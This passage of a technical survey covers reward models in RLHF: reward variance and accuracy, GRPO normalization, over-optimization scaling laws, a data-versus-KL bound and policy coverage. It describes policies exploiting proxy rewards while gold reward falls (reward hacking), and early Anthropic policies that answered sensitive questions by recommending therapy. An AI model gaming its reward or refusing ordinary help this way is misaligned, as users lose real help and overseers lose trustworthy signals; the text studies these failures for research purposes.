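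They rescaled each reward model's scores to an overall variance of 1, so a reward variance of 0.63 means that 63% of the variance is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and the policy can't learn from it. They trained with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each response with the others for the same prompt, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The shrunken reward model, with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11, raised the gold reward more slowly than models that correctly ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own pairs. In the first couple of epochs, training on the best of those models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly.

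However, the experiment does little to separate variance from accuracy. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, from 0.314 and 58.7% up to 0.630 and 66.0%. Only the artificial sixth model ranks differently on the two measures. The strong correlation between variance and gold reward also weakened in three follow-up experiments. The table gives correlations with the gain in gold reward after one epoch.

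| Starting policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The last column averages variance with accuracy on the policy's responses and on UltraFeedback pairs. This average was the best predictor in every row, which suggests that a policy needs both variance and accuracy from its reward model. In the last experiment, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, so differences in variance could explain little of the results.

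### Errors that speed up training

Reward variance at the start of training can mislead, because it changes as the policy changes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) covers all of training and sorts reward errors by their effect on the gold reward.

A reward model's error is usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the average for the policy's responses, since training makes that response rarer anyway. It is also harmless if the policy almost never writes the response. The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which can lead to over-optimization. But a middling score for a bad response can also do harm if the response is common, because the policy may drift toward it and stop improving. For the same reason, giving a mediocre response a low score can help if the policy writes it more often than the best one.

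The three-response example shows all of this if training follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty. The average gold reward starts at 0.265, and the time units are arbitrary.

| Scores for A, B and C | Reward variance at the start | Time to reach a gold reward of 0.45 | Time to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.245 | 6 | never |
| 0, 0.5, 1 (the gold reward) | 0.072 | 12 | about 220 |
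| 0, 0.01, 1 | 0.019 | 35 | about 51 |

Higher variance makes training reach the lower target faster. The reward model with the lowest variance reaches the higher target much sooner than the others, and sooner even than the gold reward. Under the gold reward, B's logit at first rises about eight times as fast as C's, because B is so much more common. Soon the policy writes B nearly every time, the variance collapses, and C's probability has to climb back from about 1%. Scoring B at 0.01 greatly underrates it but keeps the policy from shifting to B first.

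Shang and colleagues prove that this kind of delay can be arbitrarily long. As the best response's starting probability $p$ shrinks, the time needed under the gold reward grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$. If the mediocre response gets the lowest score instead, the time grows no faster than $p^{-1}$. The guaranteed ratio between these two times grows so slowly that the best response would have to be ten trillion times less likely at the start for the ratio to increase tenfold.

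The proof also assumes that learning one response has no direct effect on the logits of the others. Shang and colleagues show that if the best and mediocre responses are similar enough, learning the mediocre one can help the policy reach the best one. Such similarity may be common in language models, where a decent answer often shares most of its content with an excellent one.

One experiment used prompts with two extra instructions, such as to start with a verb and to make each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. A 1.7B policy got either half the reward for each instruction it followed or the full reward only for following both. When one instruction was much easier, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one. The all-or-nothing reward taught both instructions in about half the runs, and in the others the policy learned neither.

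By contrast, partial credit greatly helped the ordinary model in the AIME experiment by Clay and colleagues. The intermediate steps there were part of the full solution, whereas starting with a verb doesn't help with the alphabet.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their classification to adjust the standard accuracy measure. Each test example has a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more rejected responses $y_k^-$. Harm-aware accuracy counts the example as correct if

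$$\max_k\, r_\phi(x,y_k^-) \;<\; \max\big\{\,r_\phi(x,y^+),\;\bar V(x)\,\big\}$$

$\bar V(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, estimated from ten sampled responses. A misranking therefore doesn't count against the reward model if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. Unlike ordinary accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, this measure depends on the policy.

They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The table, calculated from their published scores, gives each measure's rank correlation with the gain in gold reward. It also shows, for each measure, how much of the best available gain a team would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on it.

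| Starting policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.11 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The new measure helped with the two Llama policies, where it picked the best of the 13 reward models. It picked the same reward model both times, so the two successes aren't independent. With OLMo it made the choice slightly worse. With Qwen3, an untuned base model, it hardly differed from ordinary accuracy, probably because the policy's own responses scored so poorly that few rejected responses fell below their average.

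With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.55 to be clearly different from zero, and none of these correlations is that high. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help either. The predictions got worse when Shang and colleagues calculated the measures on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of the training prompts. They conclude that evaluating reward models reliably is still an open problem.

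### Does GRPO remove the need for variance?

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would largely undo the change that made training with ArmoRM so slow in the Pythia experiment. Razin and colleagues repeated some experiments with GRPO, but only with other reward models.

Rescaling doesn't make the scores more informative, though. In the three-response example, suppose GRPO samples responses in groups of eight and uses the accurate scores of 0, 0.01 and 1. About 85% of groups will contain no C, and in nearly all of those, GRPO enlarges the gap of 0.01 between A and B into a full-sized advantage. This is useful here because B is better, but GRPO would enlarge an error just as much.

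Learned reward models often make errors of that size. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, removing the division improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and made responses more varied. With sparse, noise-free rewards, removing it had little effect. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. For a given level of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so prompts with the least variance get the noisiest updates.

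Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, as GRPO does, can also distort accurate rewards. In *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a model to forecast events, the division pushed the model's probabilities toward extremes, making them steadily worse, although its top choice was right about as often. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend items and scores them by how many people named each item. If one recommendation in a group matches the choice of one person out of 40, GRPO can give it the same advantage as a unanimous choice. A 3B model trained this way diverged after about 850 steps, but a 2B model with a control on length trained normally, and the division even helped.

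With pass-or-fail rewards, the division doesn't fully remove the effect of variance. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update is still proportional to the group's standard deviation, so prompts whose responses are most evenly split between passing and failing have the largest effect.

Multiplying every score by a constant above 1 increases the variance, but Razin and colleagues found that this didn't change the trends with RLOO, probably because it magnifies the noise in the gradient by the same factor. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, change the spacing of the scores instead. Their method maximizes the variance without changing the average or reversing any ranking, although it can create ties. On a scale from 0 to 1, four equally likely responses with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and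 0.2 would get 1, 0.8, 0 and 0.

Yang and colleagues report that this makes GRPO training more efficient. GRPO cancels any uniform rescaling of the rewards, so the benefit must come from the new spacing between them. The method carries the same risk as the division, because the gap between the second and third responses grows from 0.1 to 0.8 whether or not the reward model ranked them correctly.

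### Speed and the final result

The theorems are about the speed of training, but a team with enough compute may care more about how good the final policy is. In the Pythia experiment, policies trained with less accurate reward models lost their early lead if training went on long enough. Their gold reward leveled off sooner than that of policies trained with accurate reward models, and it sometimes fell. The latter also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

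The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective doesn't depend on optimization speed. At $\beta = 0.1$, the scores of 0, 0.01 and 1 lead to a policy that writes C 99.8% of the time, while 0, 1 and 0.5 lead to one that almost always writes B. For a long run with reliable optimization, a reward model that gives the right response its highest score matters more than high starting variance.

But low variance can also limit the final result if it comes from scores that are too small. Shrinking the scores by a factor of 1,000 acts like a much larger $\beta$, so the policy would stay close to the reference policy however long it trained. Razin and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05, so this may have contributed to the shrunken ArmoRM's poor result, although they report that changing the coefficient didn't noticeably affect the trends. A team can fix this by rescaling the scores or lowering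 $\beta$, but neither helps if the reward model can't distinguish between the responses the policy writes.

### One reward model, different policies

Since reward variance depends on which responses are likely, a reward model can suit one policy and not another. Razin and colleagues prove this with two good responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and two groups of starting policies with the same average gold reward. Policies in group $\Pi_1$ write $y_1$ fairly often and $y_2$ with a probability of at most $1/T^2$. In group $\Pi_2$ it is the other way around. Reward model $r_1$ gives a high score only to $y_1$, and $r_2$ only to $y_2$. Then

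$$\pi_0\in\Pi_1:\;\; t_\gamma(r_1)=\mathcal{O}(1),\;\; t_\gamma(r_2)=\Omega(T) \qquad\quad \pi_0\in\Pi_2:\;\; t_\gamma(r_1)=\Omega(T),\;\; t_\gamma(r_2)=\mathcal{O}(1)$$

$\mathcal{O}(1)$ means the time has a fixed upper limit, and $\Omega(T)$ means it grows at least in proportion to $T$. Each reward model is fast for one group and can be arbitrarily slow for the other.

Their experiments only partly support this. With four public reward models and three 1B policies, a different reward model was best for each policy, although the top two were nearly tied for one policy. With three policies of about 3B, the same reward model was best or tied for best every time. One reward model had the highest variance for all six policies. It produced the largest gain in its own score but never the largest gain in gold reward, because it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses.

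Shang and colleagues report a much more extreme case. A 1.8B reward model from the InternLM2 family ranked 82.8% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, about average for the 13 they tested. It produced the largest gain in gold reward for OLMo 2 1B, but it was the only one that lowered gold reward for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and it did so in repeated runs. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained Llama policy to its starting version in only 0.9% of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy was 85.0% for the Llama policy and 85.4% for OLMo, so it did not predict the difference.

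No single accuracy figure could have predicted both results. Reward quality therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy. A team that replaces its starting policy should measure accuracy and variance again on the new policy's responses. This takes little compute compared with training, and Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with ten responses each.

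## How much optimization can a given amount of preference data support?

Even a well-chosen reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the responses in the preference pairs. A dataset therefore supports only a limited amount of optimization, and any more is wasted or harmful. Researchers have measured this limit since 2022, and in September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for how the limit depends on the number of pairs.

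### The rise and fall of gold reward

Researchers usually measure how much a policy has been optimized by its KL divergence from the starting policy, in nats. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during PPO. This is probably because a small change from the starting policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size.

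That result was about the proxy reward. To see what happens to the gold reward, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labelers with a 6B reward model. Its preferences supplied up to 90,000 training pairs for proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain in gold reward followed

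$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ (not the KL coefficient here) determines how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses its whole gain by four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses its gain by 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

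Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with reward-model size, so almost all the benefit of a larger reward model came from delaying the decline. For example, if $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 1, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 55. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.8 moves the peak to about 245 and makes it 69% higher.

More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization, but the coefficients didn't follow a clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 pairs gave the same gold reward as one pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 pairs gave a much higher one. There was also weak evidence that data and reward-model size are substitutes, since two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs seemed to withstand optimization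 equally well, whether they reached that loss with more data or more parameters.

The decline requires errors in the reward model that get worse as the policy moves, such as a preference for length that was harmless among the short answers in the training data. If the errors were just independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold reward, selecting for a high proxy reward would raise the gold reward more slowly than expected, but never lower it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's ranking of the best responses matters, not its average accuracy. The best responses are also the hardest to rank. Anthropic's final reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from its early models, but only 67% of pairs from models that had already been through RLHF.

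The same pattern has appeared with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy answering medical questions earned reward for meeting a list of written criteria. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it over-optimizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings of the KL coefficient. They then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

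With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the KL constraint was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The 1B policy began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9B policy held up better, especially with IPO.

The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The result therefore doesn't show that DPO behaves like PPO in particular.

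Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to a shortage of data. Any dataset covers only a tiny part of the possible responses, so many different policies can have the same loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and two labelers compared the first two and disagreed. The DPO loss is then lowest when the policy changes the probabilities of those two by the same factor. The loss doesn't depend on the third response, which nobody judged, so a policy that almost always writes it can have the same loss as one that almost never does.

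This is hard to predict from the training statistics. Among policies of the same size, accuracy on preference pairs had no visible relationship with the win rate. Sampling fresh responses during training helps only partly. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier evidence that online versions of these methods also over-optimize, although they perform better at a given KL divergence.

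### One formula for data and KL divergence

The formulas above describe gold reward as a function of KL divergence, but a team has to fit new coefficients for every dataset. Aouad and colleagues instead include the number of comparisons, $M$, in the formula.

Their theory uses a simplified world with a fixed set of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any given prompt, each response is relevant with probability $p$. A high $p$ means that comparisons made for one prompt are often useful for another. The team chooses its $M$ pairs without any information about the rewards or the prompts to come. The starting policy doesn't depend on the rewards either, so its average reward is $\mu$. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy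 must be at most $K$. Its gain $\Delta$, the difference between its average gold reward and $\mu$, then satisfies

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once using only $K$ and once using only $M$.

The KL half starts from a general inequality. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$, the average of $f$ under $P$ is at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Let $P$ describe the trained policy's choices and $Q$ the starting policy's, and let $f$ be $t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Under the starting policy, $R$ is normally distributed, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. This gives $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

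$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved this upper bound for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The bound applies to every training algorithm.

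For the data half, note that $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. All the gain has to come from compared responses that are relevant to the prompt, and on average there are at most $2pM$ of them. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of these exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. The policy's gain can't be larger than the average of $Z$. Since $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the relevant compared responses,

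$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1+2pM) + t^2\sigma^2/2$. This bound has the same form as the one in the KL half, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the same choice of $t$ completes the proof.

The logarithm appears because the best of many random draws improves slowly. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above it.

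Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large budgets, a policy can achieve at least about 71% of the upper bound. To do this, a team compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which lets it rank them all, and the policy picks the best of a random group of about $e^K$ relevant ones. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

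### Matching the KL budget to the data

The formula implies that the KL budget $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, while a larger one risks over-optimization without improving the bound. In best-of-N, the KL divergence is about $\log N - 1$, so $N$ should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

In this theory, however, too large a budget doesn't cause a decline. The ideal proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimizing harder against it never lowers the average gold reward. The decline in real runs comes from reward models that give overconfident scores to unfamiliar responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reduces this error in best-of-N by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score. As N increased, performance rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-N but kept improving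 with the penalty. Such a penalty can prevent a decline without adding any information beyond what the comparisons contain.

More data raises the bound very slowly. The table shows the largest possible gain on the data side, in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| Comparisons | Data side of the minimum, $p = 1$ | Largest gain, $p = 1$ | Largest gain, $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.8 | 2.3 |
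| 6,000 | 9.4 nats | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 60,000 | 11.7 nats | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2 | 4.2 |

At $p = 1$, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the bound by a factor of about 1.4. Doubling the bound would take about a trillion comparisons. If only 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt, the same 500-fold increase raises the bound by a factor of about 1.8, because there is so little relevant data to start with.

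### Testing the data side

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They trained the proxies on 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with 300 pairs of responses per prompt. For the test, a 4B policy generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers applied best-of-N to these responses and recorded the highest gold reward at any N up to 8,192.

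For the 0.6B proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten dataset sizes. A line in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and a line in $M$ only 57.1%. More data therefore had strongly diminishing returns. The result held when best-of-N was replaced with a reweighting of the same responses that approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. It also held when noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

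The evidence for the square root is weaker. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the 0.6B proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two functions are hard to tell apart over this range of dataset sizes, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ departs from a line in $\log M$ by at most about 4% of its total change. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. But the fitted lines had a free intercept, while the theory predicts a gain proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, so even a perfect fit wouldn't confirm the predicted 1.4-fold increase.

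The datasets also grew by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 pairs per prompt. The gains could therefore reflect the wider range of prompts as much as the larger number of comparisons.

The experiment also departs from the theory's assumptions. In the theory, a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it, and the near-optimal strategy compares each response with many others. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one pair, and none of the test responses had been compared. Taken literally, the theory implies that there would be no gain. The gain came from the reward model generalizing from one text to another, which the theory represents only through $p$. The formula is therefore a well-motivated description of these results, but it does not prove that trained reward models must behave this way.

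The experiment didn't test the minimum either, since it used the best N for each dataset and fitted only the effect of $M$. At $p = 1$, the upper bound would switch from the data term to the KL term at about 1,500 comparisons, because best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of only about 8 nats. For the strategy that nearly achieves the bound, the data term would still be smaller at 300,000 comparisons. These estimates are too far apart for the theory to locate the switch.

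Finally, the gold reward was a model, and people's labels may contain shared biases that the simulated noise doesn't include. No policy was trained either, and PPO or GRPO can move a policy much further than best-of-8,192 does.

### A binding constraint in its clearest form

Despite these gaps, the formula is the clearest case of a binding constraint in preference optimization. Its two inputs, the amount of data and the KL budget, enter through a minimum, as in the Leontief function. Each half of the proof holds however large the other input is, so more of one input cannot make up for too little of the other. Both sides of the minimum are also in the same units, which avoids the choice of scale that makes reward accuracy awkward to use as an input.

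Suppose the KL budget is 5 nats and the data side is 12. Raising the budget to 6 increases the bound by 10%, while no amount of new data changes it. If the budget is 14 instead, raising it further doesn't change the bound, but ten times as much data increases the bound by 8%. This raises the data side to 14.3, so the KL budget becomes the limit again.

### Which side is a run on?

A team can't determine how much optimization its preference data supports by comparing its run's KL divergence with $\log M$, because the value of $p$ is unknown and different optimizers reach very different KL divergences for the same improvement. Best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimize, and many changes to a policy's wording raise its KL divergence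 without affecting the reward. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the first PPO run used about 1,000 preference pairs, which puts the data side of the formula at 7.6 nats at most, but its gold reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. For PPO or GRPO, the formula can suggest how the best KL divergence changes with the amount of data, but not its value.

A more reliable method is to save several checkpoints of the policy and plot an independent measure of quality against KL divergence. If quality is still rising at the last checkpoint, the run is probably limited by its KL budget, and more steps or a weaker penalty should help. If quality has leveled off or fallen while the proxy reward kept rising, the reward model is the limit, and the team should go back to an earlier checkpoint or improve the reward model. DPO runs need early checkpoints, since the best one may come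 within the first quarter of the data.

Increasing the KL penalty is unlikely to help a run whose gold reward has already peaked. Lambert expects a stronger penalty to reduce over-optimization at a given KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues found no such benefit. In their runs, the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their other settings.

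The independent measure can be a second reward model. Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized the policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores were similar early in training, but later the second was lower. The warning sign is that the second score stops rising. A gap alone is not a reason to stop training, because random errors can open one while quality is still improving. This check can miss a problem if both reward models have learned the same bias from the same labelers. It is also somewhat pessimistic, since each reward model is trained on only half the data.

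A single run can over-optimize on some prompts and under-optimize on others, which an average over all prompts can hide. Some of Anthropic's early policies answered any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the preference data, where the reward model had few examples, but their helpfulness scores were well within the range. Anthropic concluded that it had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness, and it partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

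For best-of-N, a team can calculate the whole curve without further training. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, score a sample of responses with both the reward model and a more trusted but expensive judge. If $g(u)$ is the average gold reward of responses at percentile $u$ of the proxy reward, the expected gold reward of best-of-N is

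$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Their algorithm looks for the N at which this stops rising. It relies on a theorem that the average gold reward can change direction at most once as N increases. The theorem is stated for any bounded gold reward, and in that form it is false. Suppose the gold reward is 1 between the 90th and 99th percentiles and above the 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average is then 0.09 at N = 1, 0.71 at N = 25, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and 0.99 at N = 50,000. For best-of-N, the theorem does hold if $g$ itself changes direction at most once. Plotting the whole curve is therefore safer than stopping at the first peak.

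A team can also test directly whether the amount of data is the limit by training a second reward model on fewer pairs and repeating the run. If quality at the same KL divergence doesn't change, the amount of data probably isn't the limit. The cut has to be large, though. With 100,000 pairs and $p = 1$, removing half of them lowers the data side of the bound by only 3%, which variation between runs could easily hide. Removing 90% lowers it by 10%.

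If the run is limited by data, the source of new pairs may matter more than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that pairs are chosen without any information about the rewards, but pairs written by a partly trained policy concentrate on responses that already score well. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, four rounds of collecting pairs from the latest policy and retraining the reward model on all of them prevented the collapse seen in the first round, although the gains shrank after the third. To test the source of the pairs separately from their number, Anthropic trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from its early models and another on an equally large mixture, two thirds of which came from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

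## When is the starting policy the limit?

Pairs from a better policy help partly because that policy generates better responses to compare. If a policy almost never gives a good answer to some prompt, labelers rarely see one to prefer, and PPO and GRPO rarely sample one to reinforce. This poor coverage can keep a run from improving even when the reward model is excellent.

### How often does a good response turn up?

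If the policy writes a good response to a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ samples contains at least one good response with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. When $p$ is 0.001, this probability is 0.8% for a group of 8 and 6% for a group of 64. With groups of 8, it would take about 125 groups, on average, to get a good response to reinforce.

If a program marks each answer right or wrong, a group of wrong answers produces no update, so the stall is easy to see. The stall is harder to see with a learned reward model, because its scores differ even when every response is mediocre. Training then reinforces the best of these responses, and the reward keeps rising.

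The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, by contrast, doesn't depend on sampling. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would raise the probability of a response that scores 0.7 above all the others from 0.1% to 52%.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what poor coverage costs. For a prompt $x$, they compare the starting policy with some better policy $\pi^*$:

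$$C(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A high $C$ means poor coverage. If $\pi^*$ always writes one particular response, $C$ is 1 divided by that response's starting probability, or 1,000 in the example. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that every method, in its worst case, falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

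This is because a rare response hardly affects an average. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model can misjudge our one-in-a-thousand response by 0.32 and still have an excellent $\varepsilon^2$ of 0.0001, because $0.001 \times 0.32^2$ is only about 0.0001.

For best-of-N, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $N$ is large enough relative to $C$. The first term shrinks as more samples make a good response likelier to turn up. The second grows, because more samples also give the reward model more chances to pick something it overrates. Poor coverage therefore forces a team to take the large samples that a flawed reward model handles worst. With the best choice of $N$, the bound is roughly $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, so halving $C$ is worth as much as halving the squared error. In that bound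 coverage and reward accuracy are substitutes. When $N$ is far below $C$ they look more like complements, since even a perfect reward model choosing from 64 samples would find our response only 6% of the time.

Better exploration doesn't remove the need to draw many samples. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study a simplified class of policies, using the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities instead of the average in the formula above. Ordinary online DPO can need as many labels as that ratio, up to a cap set by $\beta$. Methods that seek out informative responses need far fewer labels, but they must still draw about as many samples as ordinary online DPO needs labels.

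### Does training go beyond the starting policy?

Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using tasks with checkable answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. In one experiment they trained a 7B base model with GRPO and tested it on held-out competition problems, allowing up to 256 attempts at each.

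| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model was much more reliable, but it could solve a narrower range of problems. On AIME 2024, a similar policy solved 19 of the 30 problems given many attempts, while the base model solved the same 19 and four others. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the base model's good answers more frequent but adds no new ones. A practitioner's report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes the same pattern in a 14B model, which gained 2.1 points at pass@1 but fell behind its base model at pass@64.

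Even if that conclusion is right, coverage didn't limit this run. After 450 steps, the policy solved 28% of problems in one attempt, while the starting policy could solve 69% when given 256 attempts. Training may not be able to close all of that gap in practice, because GRPO rarely has a correct answer to reinforce when the policy solves a problem only once in 256 attempts. But a team in this position should probably examine its training before its starting policy.

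Base models may owe some of their high pass@256 scores to lucky guesses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if an 8B language model also accepted the reasoning behind it. By that measure, a trained 32B model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But guessing can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest school problems that each model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The two models' pass@k curves also crossed on coding tests, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass.

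In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. It raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points when the reinforcement learning problems were slightly longer than those in pretraining and the base model could still solve some of them. Reinforcement learning also made the skill carry over to a new kind of story problem when such problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or were absent.

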